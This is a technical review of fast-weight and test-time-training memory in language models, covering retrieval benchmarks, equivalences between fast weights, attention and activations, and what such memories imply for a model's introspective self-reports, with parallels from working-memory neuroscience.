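| Long random identifier | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

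An 8K window covers 6.25% of a 128K-token text, so a model that could find the pass key only inside the window would score about 0.06 if the hiding places were spread evenly. The shorter texts fit the same pattern. The window covers 50%, 25% and 12.5% of texts of 16K, 32K and 64K tokens, and TTT-E2E scored 0.46, 0.24 and 0.13. So the fast weights appear to have contributed almost nothing to finding the pass key.

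*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* presents this as an expected result of compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant. A random number in the middle of a novel doesn't help predict the rest, but the topic, style and characters' names do, and a model can absorb those without keeping any particular sentence. This reasonably explains the lower loss, but no experiment identified what the weights had stored. Calling it "gist" is therefore an interpretation of two measurements, average prediction and exact recall.

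Fast weights can score higher than this. In Behrouz and colleagues' tests, Titans' memory retrieved 80.2% of hidden numbers at 16,000 tokens without attention. In the TTT-E2E comparison, a key-value memory built similarly to Titans retrieved 43% at that length, no more than the window alone.

Differences in training could explain the conflict. The models in the TTT-E2E comparison did about 95% of their training on texts of 8K tokens, which fit entirely within the attention window, so training did little to make the memory store details. Titans' memory, by contrast, worked without attention. Another model in the comparison supports this explanation, because it shows that a memory can hold details the model has not learned to retrieve. That model had full attention in one layer out of six, so its cache still held every token, but at 128K tokens it scored only 0.21, 0.29 and 0.06.

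All of these experiments measured prediction and recall in models with fast weights. None of them tested whether the models could report remembering an earlier passage or where an answer came from. They do show that earlier text can improve a model's predictions even when the model cannot reproduce a given string from it. A model that said "I have no record of that number" could be right about the number and still be influenced by the passage around it.

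TTT-E2E also learns from its own output. After generating 1K tokens, it takes a gradient step on them, just as it does on the user's text. In a test of this, the 3-billion-parameter models continued 8K-token passages from books for another 8K tokens, and Qwen3-8B, a separate model, was used to measure how likely the text was. TTT-E2E's continuations scored better than those of full attention, and about 20 samples that the researchers read looked reasonable. The test did not measure factual errors. If the model wrote a false statement about itself, the next gradient step would make that statement slightly more likely.

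### Adding fast weights to existing models

TTT-E2E was 3.4 times slower to train than full attention at 8K tokens, where most training takes place. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, modify an already trained model instead of starting from scratch. They keep its attention and turn the last matrix of some MLPs into fast weights.

The model reads the text in chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens. For each token, the matrix's input is the key, and a learned mixture of nearby upcoming tokens is the value. After each chunk, the model adds the products of the values and keys to the matrix. Apart from the choice of value, this is the additive rule from the 1990s, applied to weights that already hold general knowledge.

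Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base the same further training on about 35 billion tokens, with fast weights in only one copy. They tested both on RULER, a benchmark that consists largely of finding and tracking items in long texts. Fast weights raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, the score fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%. Two other models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, also improved.

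Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) did not find the same benefit. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, they applied their version of In-Place TTT to four released models and averaged RULER scores at context lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. All four models scored lower than they had originally, but the same further training without fast weights also lowered the scores of three of them. Compared with that further training alone, In-Place TTT raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.8 points and lowered the other three models' scores by 0.4 to 2.0 points. The team used at most 2 billion tokens of further training, so the method may need more.

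Their own method, TTT-NTP, instead uses the vector that the same layer computes for the next token as the value. It raised the average on all four models, by 2.9 to 4.1 points. The model first reads the user's prompt normally, then calculates in one step the change to the matrix that best fits up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt, with a penalty for large changes.

Fitting all the pairs together avoids a weakness of the delta rule, which stores the latest pair at the expense of earlier ones. The fitting method can matter a great deal. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the joint calculation with a simple sum of products, Llama's average fell from 59.7% to 12.6% because the sum wrote far too strongly along directions common to many keys.

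Both teams modified released models that kept full attention, so the prompt was still in the key-value cache when the models answered. Their scores show that fast weights can help a model use a text it can still consult, but not how much it could recall from the fast weights alone. Feng and colleagues came closer to testing this with 4-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch and that could attend only to a recent window. Fast weights raised these models' RULER score from 9.9% to 26.8% at 8,000 tokens, but only from 5.1% to 7.6% at 16,000.

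In most designs, each layer has its own fast weights. In the later *Universal Test-Time Training*, all layers share one memory, so an early layer can read what a late layer wrote during the previous chunk. At equal memory size, sharing raised accuracy on the RULER benchmark by 2.1 points to 27.9% in a model with 760 million parameters. Sharing could in principle let a model process its own earlier conclusions again, but the tests measured only prediction and retrieval.

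Released products use the simplest form of this family, the gated delta-rule layers in models such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi K3. The published results for the other designs come from research models with up to 1.3 billion parameters for TTT layers, 3 billion for TTT-E2E and 14 billion for In-Place TTT.

### Resetting the memory or keeping it

Most of these designs discard what they have learned when a text ends.

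| Design | What changes during use | What the memory learns to predict | After the text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layer | A small model in each layer | The value, from the key | Returns to learned starting weights |
| Titans | An MLP beside or between attention layers | The value, from the key | Usually cleared, though the update rule does not require it |
| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks | The next token | Returns to learned starting weights |
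| In-Place TTT | The last matrix of some existing MLPs | A mixture of upcoming tokens | Returns to the trained weights |
| TTT-NTP | The last matrix of some existing MLPs | The same layer's vector for the next token | Returns to the trained weights after each answer |

Zhoubian and colleagues describe the memory in Titans as able to accumulate information across episodes. The equations allow this, since they keep updating the memory for as long as text arrives. But Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *ATLAS*, a successor to Titans from an overlapping team at Google, that typically no learning carries over to a new, independent context once the memory is cleared. For that reason, they prefer the term "test-time memorization" to "test-time training".

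One reason to reset the weights is to stop information leaking from one text into the next, which in a public service might belong to someone else. Feng and colleagues restore the trained weights at the end of each document for this reason. Another reason is that the outer loop trains the starting weights for one text at a time. That training doesn't prepare a model to read Ana's hundredth conversation with weights altered by the previous 99.

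Resetting is optional. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* cites an experiment in which a robot learned from its own video stream and improved much more without the reset. Successive video frames show the same workplace, so what the robot learned from one remained useful for the next. The same might be true of one person's conversations with an assistant.

To keep the memory, an operator would have to save a separate copy for each user. For the 760-million-parameter version of TTT-E2E, 88 million fast weights at two bytes each take up 176 megabytes per user. The saved copy would also work only with the slow weights that produced it. If the developer retrained the model, the old fast weights might no longer have the same effect in the new network, and there would be no list of stored facts from which to rebuild them.

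## Whether fast weights differ from activations

One can describe fast weights as activations, or a transformer's cache as weights, without changing the model's outputs. The name "weights" is therefore little reason to think that this kind of memory is more hidden from the model than activations are. Kinds of memory do differ, but the differences don't match the distinction between weights and activations.

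### A matrix that is also a state

Fast weights already fit the definition of activations, because the network computes them while processing a particular input.

In the comparison by Irie and Gershman, the older recurrent network updates its vector s with each token:

sₜ = σ(Asₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ)

Here x is the current token's vector, A and B are slow weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The vector s starts at zero and is the network's only record of the text so far. A fast-weight matrix also records the text, but in a table of numbers instead of a list. Sun and colleagues likewise describe the weights inside their TTT layer as a hidden state, not a parameter, with respect to the outer loop.

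Sun and colleagues define their layer as having a new set of weights after every token, but their faster implementation never computes most of these sets. It calculates the outputs for each batch of 16 tokens directly, along with the weights at the end of the batch. This gives the same outputs and makes training more than five times faster.

### Attention as a learner that keeps every example

Fast weights learn from the text during use, but attention fits that description too. A simple way to estimate a house's price from a list of earlier sales is to average the sale prices, giving more weight to similar houses. Statisticians call this the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. "Training" it just means adding another sale to the list.

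Sun and colleagues proved that softmax attention is this estimator. The keys are the earlier houses' descriptions, the values are their prices, and the query is the new house's description. The resemblance between a key and a query is e raised to their dot product. Attention is therefore a test-time learner that keeps every example, whereas a TTT layer compresses the examples into a model of fixed size. The proof doesn't lead to a new way of running attention, because the estimator has no optimization problem to solve.

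Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a general framework called "test-time regression" in 2025. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) explains that each kind of layer fits a function from keys to values as it processes the input. Linear attention and DeltaNet fit a matrix, and softmax attention fits a weighted average.

The link with linear attention also holds in trained models. Sun and colleagues built two language models with 125 million parameters, one using linear attention and the other using the TTT layer that should match it, and both had a perplexity of 15.23. In their earlier work on image recognition, linear attention got 73.0% accuracy and the matching inner loop got 72.8%.

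One can also describe the cache as weights. The stored keys and values act as the two weight matrices of a small network, with a softmax between them, and the network grows with every token. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes softmax attention as such a network, built without loss from the cached keys and values.

### Test-time training as linear attention

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) proved that many memories with several layers, trained by gradient descent, also perform a form of linear attention, even though they look much less like attention than a single matrix does.

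Their theorem applies when the memory's last layer is a matrix with no added constants. Each gradient step then adds the product of two vectors to that matrix, just as a fast-weight programmer does. After t tokens, the output is

oₜ = (W₀ + Σᵢ v̂ᵢk̂ᵢᵀ) q̂ₜ

W₀ is the last layer's starting matrix. The memory's earlier layers turn the i-th key into k̂ᵢ and the current query into q̂ₜ. The effective value v̂ᵢ is the step size times the direction in which the output should move to reduce the memory's loss. Carrying over part of the previous update, as Titans does, only rescales v̂ᵢ.

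In the earlier delta-rule example, storing 10 at the key (1, 0) and then 5 at (0.6, 0.8) gave the matrix (9.4, −0.8), which equals 10 × (1, 0) plus −1 × (0.6, 0.8). A linear-attention layer that added the values 10 and −1 at those keys would have the same matrix and give the same answers.

The second effective value is −1 because the memory already returned 6 at that key. Effective values can therefore depend on everything the memory has read so far. In a deeper memory, the earlier layers also change during reading, so the effective keys and queries depend on previous text too. The theorem shows that these memories share the form of linear attention, but they can compute things that plain linear attention can't.

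### Does the memory store and retrieve?

Liu and colleagues also argue that these layers don't really memorize keys and values. For their language experiments, they used a 760-million-parameter model with LaCT, a TTT design that updates its memory in large chunks. They also tested LaCT on generating new views of a scene and ViTTT, a related design, on classifying images.

| Version | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: image quality (higher is better) | Classification: accuracy |
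|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Liu and colleagues trained these models from scratch with gradient ascent instead of descent, so that each step made the memory fit its keys and values worse. The models did about as well as the standard ones. Using the key instead of the query for lookups also made little difference.

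Two further results support the same conclusion. Taking extra gradient steps during use made the memory fit its key-value pairs better but made the model's predictions worse. In the model that generated new views, the queries also looked very different from the keys on which the memory had been trained.

The gradient-ascent result is weaker evidence than it seems. LaCT's loss rewards the memory for output that points in the same direction as the value, so reversing the gradient amounts to storing −10 instead of 10, and a later slow matrix can learn to flip the sign back. Liu and colleagues themselves give essentially this explanation. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) proves that the ascent and descent versions give identical outputs under certain conditions. We would therefore expect equal performance after retraining even if the memory stores every pair.

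This symmetry doesn't extend to a plain squared-error loss, where ascent makes old errors grow. Hu's models learned a small classification task with that loss using either direction, but they reached 79.5% accuracy with descent and 70.4% with ascent.

The other results can also be explained in ways consistent with memory. The slow weights learn to read a memory written with a certain number of steps, so extra steps could disrupt reading even if they improve storage. A lookup with a key still depends on what the memory holds at similar keys, so the experiment shows only that the layer doesn't need a separate vector for the lookup. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* similarly reports that reading a key-value memory with the key, from the weights before the latest update, changed the loss only from 2.818 to 2.819. The paper suggests that attention to a recent window may already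 supply enough local context.

Hu tested more directly whether the memory matters, using two released models with Sun and colleagues' single-matrix layer. Unlike LaCT, these models have no attention that could compensate for a disabled memory. On about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, the 760-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.77. Freezing its fast weights raised this to 54.18, and reversing the gradient without retraining raised it to 2,596. The larger model showed the same pattern.

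Those increases probably overstate how much information the fast weights hold, because the slow weights had never learned to work without them, but they do show that the model relies heavily on its updates. Error correction mattered much less. When Hu removed the part of the update that comes from the memory's own prediction and kept the size of each write the same, perplexity rose by only 2.8%. The text didn't include a test of replacing an old fact with a new one, where correction should help most.

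Perplexity is also an indirect measure of retrieval. *GradMem* (2026) reports a direct test, in which small four-layer models read a list of key-value pairs and then had to return the exact value for a given key. LaCT was among the strongest methods, although its results varied a lot between runs, especially with more pairs. So these layers can learn to retrieve stored values when the task requires it.

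Together, the experiments undermine the idea that the memory works like a dictionary, returning the value stored at each key and becoming more useful the more accurately it does so. But a TTT layer that reduces to linear attention still stores information about the text, because linear attention is itself a memory made of key-value products, as Schlag and colleagues had shown.

The results also don't cover every kind of test-time training. Liu and colleagues studied only memories that learn to predict values from keys. They expect Titans to behave the same way but didn't test it. They excluded end-to-end methods such as TTT-E2E, whose fast weights learn from errors in predicting the next token. The reversed-gradient argument would not carry over easily to these methods, since a step in the wrong direction would make the actual next token less likely.

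### A prompt as a weight change that never happens

Conversely, a prompt's effect on an ordinary transformer can be described as a change to the model's weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that reading a prompt has the same effect on a block's output as changing the block's weights and leaving the prompt out.

Let W be the first matrix of the block's MLP, which takes attention's output as its input. For a given token, attention outputs a without the prompt and a′ with it. The smallest change to W that makes up for leaving out the prompt is

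ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The change is the product of two vectors, so it has rank one, the same form as a single write to a fast-weight matrix.

For example, let W be the row (3, 1), and suppose attention outputs (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 2) with it. Multiplying these by W gives 3 and 5. If W were (5, 1) instead, multiplying (1, 0) by it would give 5, so the rest of the MLP would get the same input without the prompt as it got from the original W with the prompt.

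This change is a mathematical description of what the prompt does, and the real weights stay the same. Most transformers add attention's output directly to the block's output, so an exact match also requires changing a set of constants added at the end. Dherin and colleagues checked the formulas in a 10-layer transformer that had learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to a more realistic type of block, and confirmed it in a similar small model.

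Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of successive prompt tokens as a series of gradient steps. They point out that this is largely a matter of algebra, because any series of additions to a matrix can take that form. The formula alone therefore does not show that a transformer trains itself on its prompt.

The equivalence is limited because each token needs its own weight change. Suppose that for another token attention outputs (0, 1) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it. The original matrix turns these into 1 and 4. The changed matrix (5, 1) turns (0, 1) into 1, so it doesn't reproduce the prompt's effect on this token. The matrix (3, 4) would give the required 4. Dherin and colleagues could approximate a prompt with one fixed change in a single-layer model, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more tokens, but in general no single change is exact for every token.

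Linear attention comes closer, because it sums up the prompt in one matrix that serves every later query. Softmax attention has no such matrix.

A model's access to a memory depends on which information its later layers can extract from it, not on whether we call the memory weights or activations. A transformer can quote "My name is Ana" from its prompt even if we describe the prompt's effect as a weight change, and calling a fast-weight matrix an activation doesn't give the model a sentence to look back at.

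### The differences that remain

Memories do differ in whether they keep entries separate, whether they grow and how long they last.

| Memory | Usual name | Separate entries? | Size | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector in an older recurrent network | Activation | No | Fixed | One sequence |
| Key-value cache | Activation | Yes | Grows with the text | One session |
| Fast weights | Weights or state | No | Fixed | One sequence |
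| Change from fine-tuning | Weights | No | Fixed | Until someone changes the weights again |

By these measures, fast weights are more like the vector of an older recurrent network than like a change from fine-tuning. The cache differs from the others, even though it consists of activations.

*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) also describes the blending of stored values in a model that reads text byte by byte. This blending can erase the difference between two histories. For example, adding the value 10 at key (1, 0) and 5 at (0.6, 0.8) gives the matrix (13, 4), but so does adding 13 at (1, 0) and 4 at (0, 1). No calculation on the matrix alone can determine which pairs were added, whereas a cache would hold different entries for the two histories. Plain addition also loses the order of the pairs, unless the keys or values record it.

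Real models are less ambiguous than this because they have many matrices and their slow weights produce only certain keys and values. Fu and colleagues' classifier could often tell which of four private conditions a history contained. Cached entries can also carry traces of earlier tokens, but each belongs to a single position in the text, and attention can return to that position.

A memory of fixed size has a limited number of possible states, but the number of possible texts is unlimited, so some different texts must leave it in exactly the same state. A full cache avoids this by growing. A cache that keeps only the most recent tokens also has a fixed size, but it drops old entries whole instead of blending them.

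How long a memory lasts depends mostly on the operator, who can save or clear either a cache or fast weights. A memory that survives a conversation reset may be the only remaining record of what the user wrote.

### Which differences could affect self-reports

Liu, Hu, Dherin and their colleagues measured outputs and predictions but did not ask any model about its memory, so their results can only suggest where problems with self-reports might arise.

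Blending is the most likely problem. To say "You told me your name at the start of this conversation", a model needs the name, who supplied it and when. With a cache, the model can attend to the original sentence. A fast-weight matrix might return "Ana" but not who supplied the name or when. The slow weights could be trained to store the source along with the name, but ordinary training favors this only where it improves next-token prediction.

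Keeping fast weights between conversations could make the problem worse. In a hybrid model, the cache can supply details that the fast weights have blended together. If an operator kept the fast weights but deleted the cache, the model would have no record to check them against.

The memory's limited size matters less by itself. If a fact has disappeared completely, it can no longer affect the answer, so "I don't know" is accurate. Partial loss is more of a concern because enough of the fact might remain to influence an answer, but too little to identify it.

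Evidence from fine-tuning may only partly apply to fast weights. Fine-tuned weights and fast weights both blend facts together, so a difficulty that comes from blending could appear in both. But the outer loop trains the rest of the network to use whatever the fast weights hold, while ordinary fine-tuning doesn't specifically train a model to read the change in its own weights. A model that can't describe what fine-tuning taught it might therefore do better with fast weights, if its training rewarded accurate reports about them.

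## Using a memory and inspecting it

A model that correctly answers "What is my name?" has used its memory. Describing that memory is a different task, and some forms of the task are much harder than others.

### Five kinds of access

Suppose Ana tells an assistant her name and the city she lives in. The assistant stores both in fast weights, and the operator then deletes the text and the cache. The assistant might still have any of five kinds of access to what it stored.

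| Kind of access | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Ana wants a restaurant, and the assistant suggests one in Lisbon without mentioning where she lives | The memory changes the output |
| Cued recall | The assistant gives "Ana" as the answer to "What is my name?" | The question produces a query close to the right key |
| Listing | Asked what it knows about her, the assistant mentions her name and her city | The assistant finds facts that the question doesn't name |
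| Source | The assistant says that Ana gave her name in her first message | The memory holds who supplied the fact, and when |
| Change | The assistant says that it had her city as Porto until she corrected it | The memory holds a trace of its earlier contents |

A model can have one kind of access to its memory without the others. TTT-E2E got better at predicting a book as it read further, but it usually couldn't return a number hidden in a text of the same length. A model could also detect that something in its memory had just changed without being able to recall what had changed.

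Fu and colleagues measured influence on fast weights by swapping recurrent states between conversations, and the needle-in-a-haystack tests measured cued recall. Neither kind of test measures whether a model can list what its memory holds, identify where the contents came from, or tell when they have changed.

### What makes a report introspective

A self-report is introspective when it is accurate because the state it describes helped cause the report. A model can also describe itself accurately without introspection. For example, it may report that its memory is limited only because its training texts described language models in general that way.

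Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose this causal condition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They wanted a definition that didn't imply consciousness, and applied it to two kinds of answer from Google's Gemini models.

In the first example, Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its process. It listed brainstorming, imagery and revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

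The second concerned the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choice is. A model cannot access this setting directly, but it can read the text it writes, which the setting affects. At a low temperature, Gemini judged from its own consistent answers that its temperature was "relatively low". Comșa and Shanahan counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had shaped the report through the text. At a high temperature, the same prompt did not produce an accurate report.

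In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) objected that the condition is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly says they have a fever. The fever helped cause the answer, but the person only read a thermometer that anyone else could have read.

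A model with fast weights could meet the condition in the same way. A separate program could measure how much the weights had changed and put the figure in the prompt for the model to repeat.

Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. Under their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behavior.

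To test for such access, Song and colleagues had four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families write sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's, and they did no better than chance on either.

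In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova makes the related objection that a model's self-reports rest on public text that could equally support a judgment about some other system. She also argues that definitions of this kind cover ordinary self-monitoring, which many systems do without introspecting. For example, a phone displays an accurate battery reading that the battery helped cause.

These objections apply to memory. A model asked for the user's name might answer "Ana", read its own answer and add, "So I do remember your name." This report is accurate and the memory helped cause it, so it meets the causal condition. But anyone who read the first answer could have drawn the same conclusion.

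The causal condition is still useful because researchers can test it directly by changing a state and checking whether the report changes to match. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted representations into models' activations. The models sometimes reported them accurately, but failures were more common. Because the experiments changed activations, they apply to fast weights only by analogy. Privileged access is best treated as a further property that only some introspective reports have.

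### The argument that some of the memory stays out of reach

There is a simple argument that a model's report on its fast weights will be incomplete:

1. A model computes its report from activations.
2. Fast weights affect those activations only through the queries put to them.
3. Those queries reveal only part of what the memory holds.
4. So the report leaves out whatever the queries missed, although a later input may retrieve it and change the model's behavior.

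For example, suppose the memory is the matrix (10, 5), which stores Ana's name as the value 10 at the key (1, 0) and her city as the value 5 at the key (0, 1). Ana asks "What do you remember about me?", which happens to produce the query (1, 0) and returns 10. If the second number were 500 instead of 5, this query would still return 10, and the model would give the same report. But a later question about restaurants might produce the query (0, 1), which would return 500 instead of 5.

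In general, a query q cannot detect any change D to the memory for which Dq = 0, because

(W + D)q = Wq + Dq = Wq

Queries are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. If each key has d numbers, n independent queries leave d − n independent directions unexamined. In one of Olmo Hybrid's heads, where keys have 96 numbers, ten independent queries would leave 86 directions unexamined.

Fast weights fit the definition of activations, so the first premise, that a report is computed from activations, is informative only if "activations" means the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The last of these vectors determines the probabilities for the next token. A fast-weight matrix never passes whole to the next layer, which receives only what a query returns from the matrix. Under this narrower meaning, the premise holds for all the fast-weight designs in the earlier sections.

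But a report usually runs to many tokens, and each new token brings new queries. The relevant queries are therefore all those the model makes while reading the question and writing the answer.

In Irie and Gershman's equations for fast-weight programmers, the fast-weight matrix affects the output only when the layer multiplies it by a query. The delta rule also multiplies the matrix by each new key, but it uses the result to update the matrix. TTT-E2E has no separate query, so the input to each updated MLP serves as the query.

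The second premise is true, but it also holds for slow weights and the key-value cache. A model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France is stored in slow weights, which affect the output only when the network multiplies activations by them. The key-value cache affects the output only through queries. Transformers still routinely describe their own prompts, so this property alone doesn't prevent a report.

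Softmax attention can pick out one entry, while a fast-weight matrix returns a blend of entries. Irie and Gershman rate retrieval precision as high for transformers and low for fast-weight programmers, and they write that transformers still do much better on tasks that need precise retrieval.

A cache also makes it easier to list what is stored. Once a transformer has retrieved one word of a sentence, it can use that word and its position to find the next, and so work through the text in order. A model with a fast-weight matrix can do this only if its slow weights stored a link from each word to the next.

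If the memory is a single matrix, queries can recover all of it. When keys have d numbers, d independent queries are enough. For example, if the matrix is (13, 4), the query (1, 0) returns the first number, 13. The query (0.6, 0.8) returns 11, so the second number x must satisfy 0.6 × 13 + 0.8x = 11, which gives x = 4. Each head in Olmo Hybrid makes one query per token, so an answer of about 100 tokens could in principle cover everything in one head.

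In practice, several things make it hard for a model to read out the whole matrix by querying it. The slow weights determine the queries, and they are trained to predict the next token, not to produce queries that cover every direction. Most tokens also write to the memory, so successive queries read slightly different matrices. The model would also have to store the results. The outputs of 96 queries contain as many numbers as the matrix itself, and the layer mixes them with the outputs of its other heads. A hybrid model can keep some of this information in its cache, but a model with only fast weights would have to write it into another memory of fixed size.

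Deeper memories can hold information that no query can reveal. In the earlier example, one small memory had w = 1 and a = 2, and the other had w = 0.5 and a = 4. Both return exactly twice any query, so no set of queries could tell them apart. But because their parameters differed, they gave different answers after the same gradient step.

The conclusion holds for any particular report whose queries left something out, but training could give the model better queries or an additional signal that would let it report the missing content.

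A general query could retrieve a whole category of facts. Suppose the slow weights give every fact about the user a key that starts with 1. The name has the key (1, 1, 0) and the value (10, 0), and the city has the key (1, 0, 1) and the value (0, 5). If the layer simply adds the pairs to its matrix, the query (1, 0, 0) returns (10, 5), which contains both facts in separate positions. The query (0, 1, 0) still returns the name alone.

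This method has its own capacity limit, since a value with two numbers can keep only two facts apart, and a third would blend with them in the listing. Training would also have to reward such keys and queries, for example with conversations in which users ask what the model knows about them.

Later layers could also receive the size of each write error, or the record of recent surprise in Titans, as a sign that a piece of information is new. Cerruti and colleagues built such a path for the write error but tested it only on prediction.

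An error signal would still show only part of how the memory changes. It could show that a write was large, but not what the memory held before. It would also miss forgetting. If a forgetting gate shrinks the memory from (10, 0) to (9, 0) and the layer writes nothing, the stored value changes with no write error.

### Even the whole matrix does not fix its history

Recovering its entire matrix might not be enough for a model to determine what it had stored. As the previous section showed, adding the values 10 and 5 at one pair of keys can give the same matrix, (13, 4), as adding 13 and 4 at another pair. More queries wouldn't help, because every query returns the same answer in both cases.

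Listing what is stored is complicated because the matrix determines what any query will return, but not which pairs were written to it. A model that reported "I stored a 13 and a 4" could therefore be describing the matrix correctly even if it had stored different values.

The delta rule has the same problem, particularly with corrections. Suppose Ana says she lives in Porto, which the layer stores as 7 at the key (1, 0), and later says she lives in Lisbon, which it stores as 10 at the same key. With a write strength of 1, the memory ends up as (10, 0), the same as if she had mentioned only Lisbon. The model can name her city correctly in both cases, but you can't tell from this memory whether she ever gave a different one.

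The same applies to sources. If the slow weights produce the same key and value for Ana's own statement as for a document that mentions her, the two leave identical traces. If the model then outputs "You told me", that attribution is a guess, even if it is correct.

Real models are less ambiguous than these small examples. A model could also store the source or time with each fact, or keep an earlier copy of the memory for comparison, but both require storing more information. Better queries alone can't recover a source that was never stored, so finding where a fact came from or what has changed in the memory is harder than listing what it contains.

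### Silent memories in the brain

Neuroscientists similarly ask whether the human brain can hold a memory in its connections while the neurons involved are quiet. Irie and Gershman speculate that a fast-weight matrix could correspond to the density of AMPA receptors. These proteins help determine how strongly one neuron drives another, and their effect can change within seconds.

Working memory is the ability to hold information for a few seconds while using it. *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* recounts that studies since the 1970s have linked it to neurons that keep firing while the information is held. In 2008 Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed an alternative model, in which a short burst of firing temporarily strengthens the connections of a group of neurons. The neurons can then fall silent, and a general input that carries no information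 about the item can make the group fire again. Researchers call this "activity-silent" working memory.

In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could remember something they had not consciously seen. They flashed a square in one of 20 positions, then a second image that made the square hard to see. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the 17 participants had to say where the square had been and how clearly they had seen it.

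When participants reported seeing nothing, they still chose the square's exact position 22.4% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. After the full 4-second delay, they did so 21.1% of the time. Magnetic recordings of the brain contained information about an unseen square's position for about half a second, but the researchers could not detect it during the rest of the delay.

Participants might have seen some of these squares and mislabeled them, or they might have guessed a position at once and consciously remembered the guess. In either case, their brain activity should have shown the same lasting drop in certain rhythms as on trials where they did see the square, but Trübutschek and colleagues found no such drop. Their simulations showed that slowly fading changes in connections could explain the results.

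In a different experiment, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues looked for silent memories by stimulating the brain (*Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour*, 2017). They showed people two striped patterns to remember and later flashed a bright, neutral image. The image was the same on every trial, but the brain's electrical response to it depended on the orientation of the remembered stripes. This was true even for a pattern that participants were not attending to at the time and that the researchers could no longer detect in the signal before the flash. When participants had been cued to forget a pattern, the flash revealed no trace of it.

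The flash works somewhat like a query, because the response to a fixed input depends on the stored state. But the memory may not have been silent. Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalyzed the same recordings and found that the strength of alpha waves, a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second, carried information about the unattended pattern throughout the delay. They argue that the original analysis lacked the statistical power to detect an active but weak memory, and that the flash made it easier to detect by reducing random variation between trials. In their *Correction* (2022), they withdrew one small graph and a sentence from the reanalysis, but the alpha-wave finding doesn't depend on either.

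The dispute continues. Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026), in *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, argue that the alpha waves show which item a person is prioritizing, not how the brain stores it. But *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* points out that errors are more likely on trials where sustained firing is weaker. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, note that brain imaging measures only activity, which makes it hard to settle whether the connections alone hold a memory.

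Recordings from individual neurons have the same limit. In *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation*, the trace of a previous stimulus in the prefrontal cortex of macaques disappeared when a new stimulus arrived, and later came back. Another part of the brain could have held the information in the meantime.

Some memories may be silent and still be reportable. Wolff and colleagues' participants could answer questions about the unattended pattern when its turn came. Trübutschek and colleagues' participants denied seeing the square, but this may be because of how they first perceived it rather than how their brains stored it. Their results still show that people can succeed at cued recall without correctly reporting where the information came from.

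Such a memory may also be less useful than a conscious one. In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, participants failed to redirect their attention flexibly based on stimuli they had not consciously seen.

Fast weights can certainly hold information without ongoing activity, because the operator can stop the model, save the matrix and load it again later. Which kinds of access the model then has to that information is an open question.

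### What an outside observer can read

The argument about queries applies to a model in normal use. An observer with a copy of the slow and fast weights can read every number in the matrix directly. The observer can also run the model many times from the same saved state, with a different question each time, so one question doesn't alter the memory before the next. In an ordinary conversation, a question becomes part of the text the model reads and may change the memory it is meant to test.

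An observer can learn even more from copies of the memory made before and after a message. In the delta-rule example, the memory went from (10, 0) to (9.4, −0.8), so the weight difference is (−0.6, −0.8). If the observer knows that the key had length 1 and the write strength was 1, they can read this difference as a correction of −1 at the key (0.6, 0.8). The old matrix returned 6 at that key, so the new value must be 5. Storing −5 at the opposite key would have had the same effect. After a second write in a different direction, the difference is the sum of the two changes, and this calculation no longer identifies either key-value pair.

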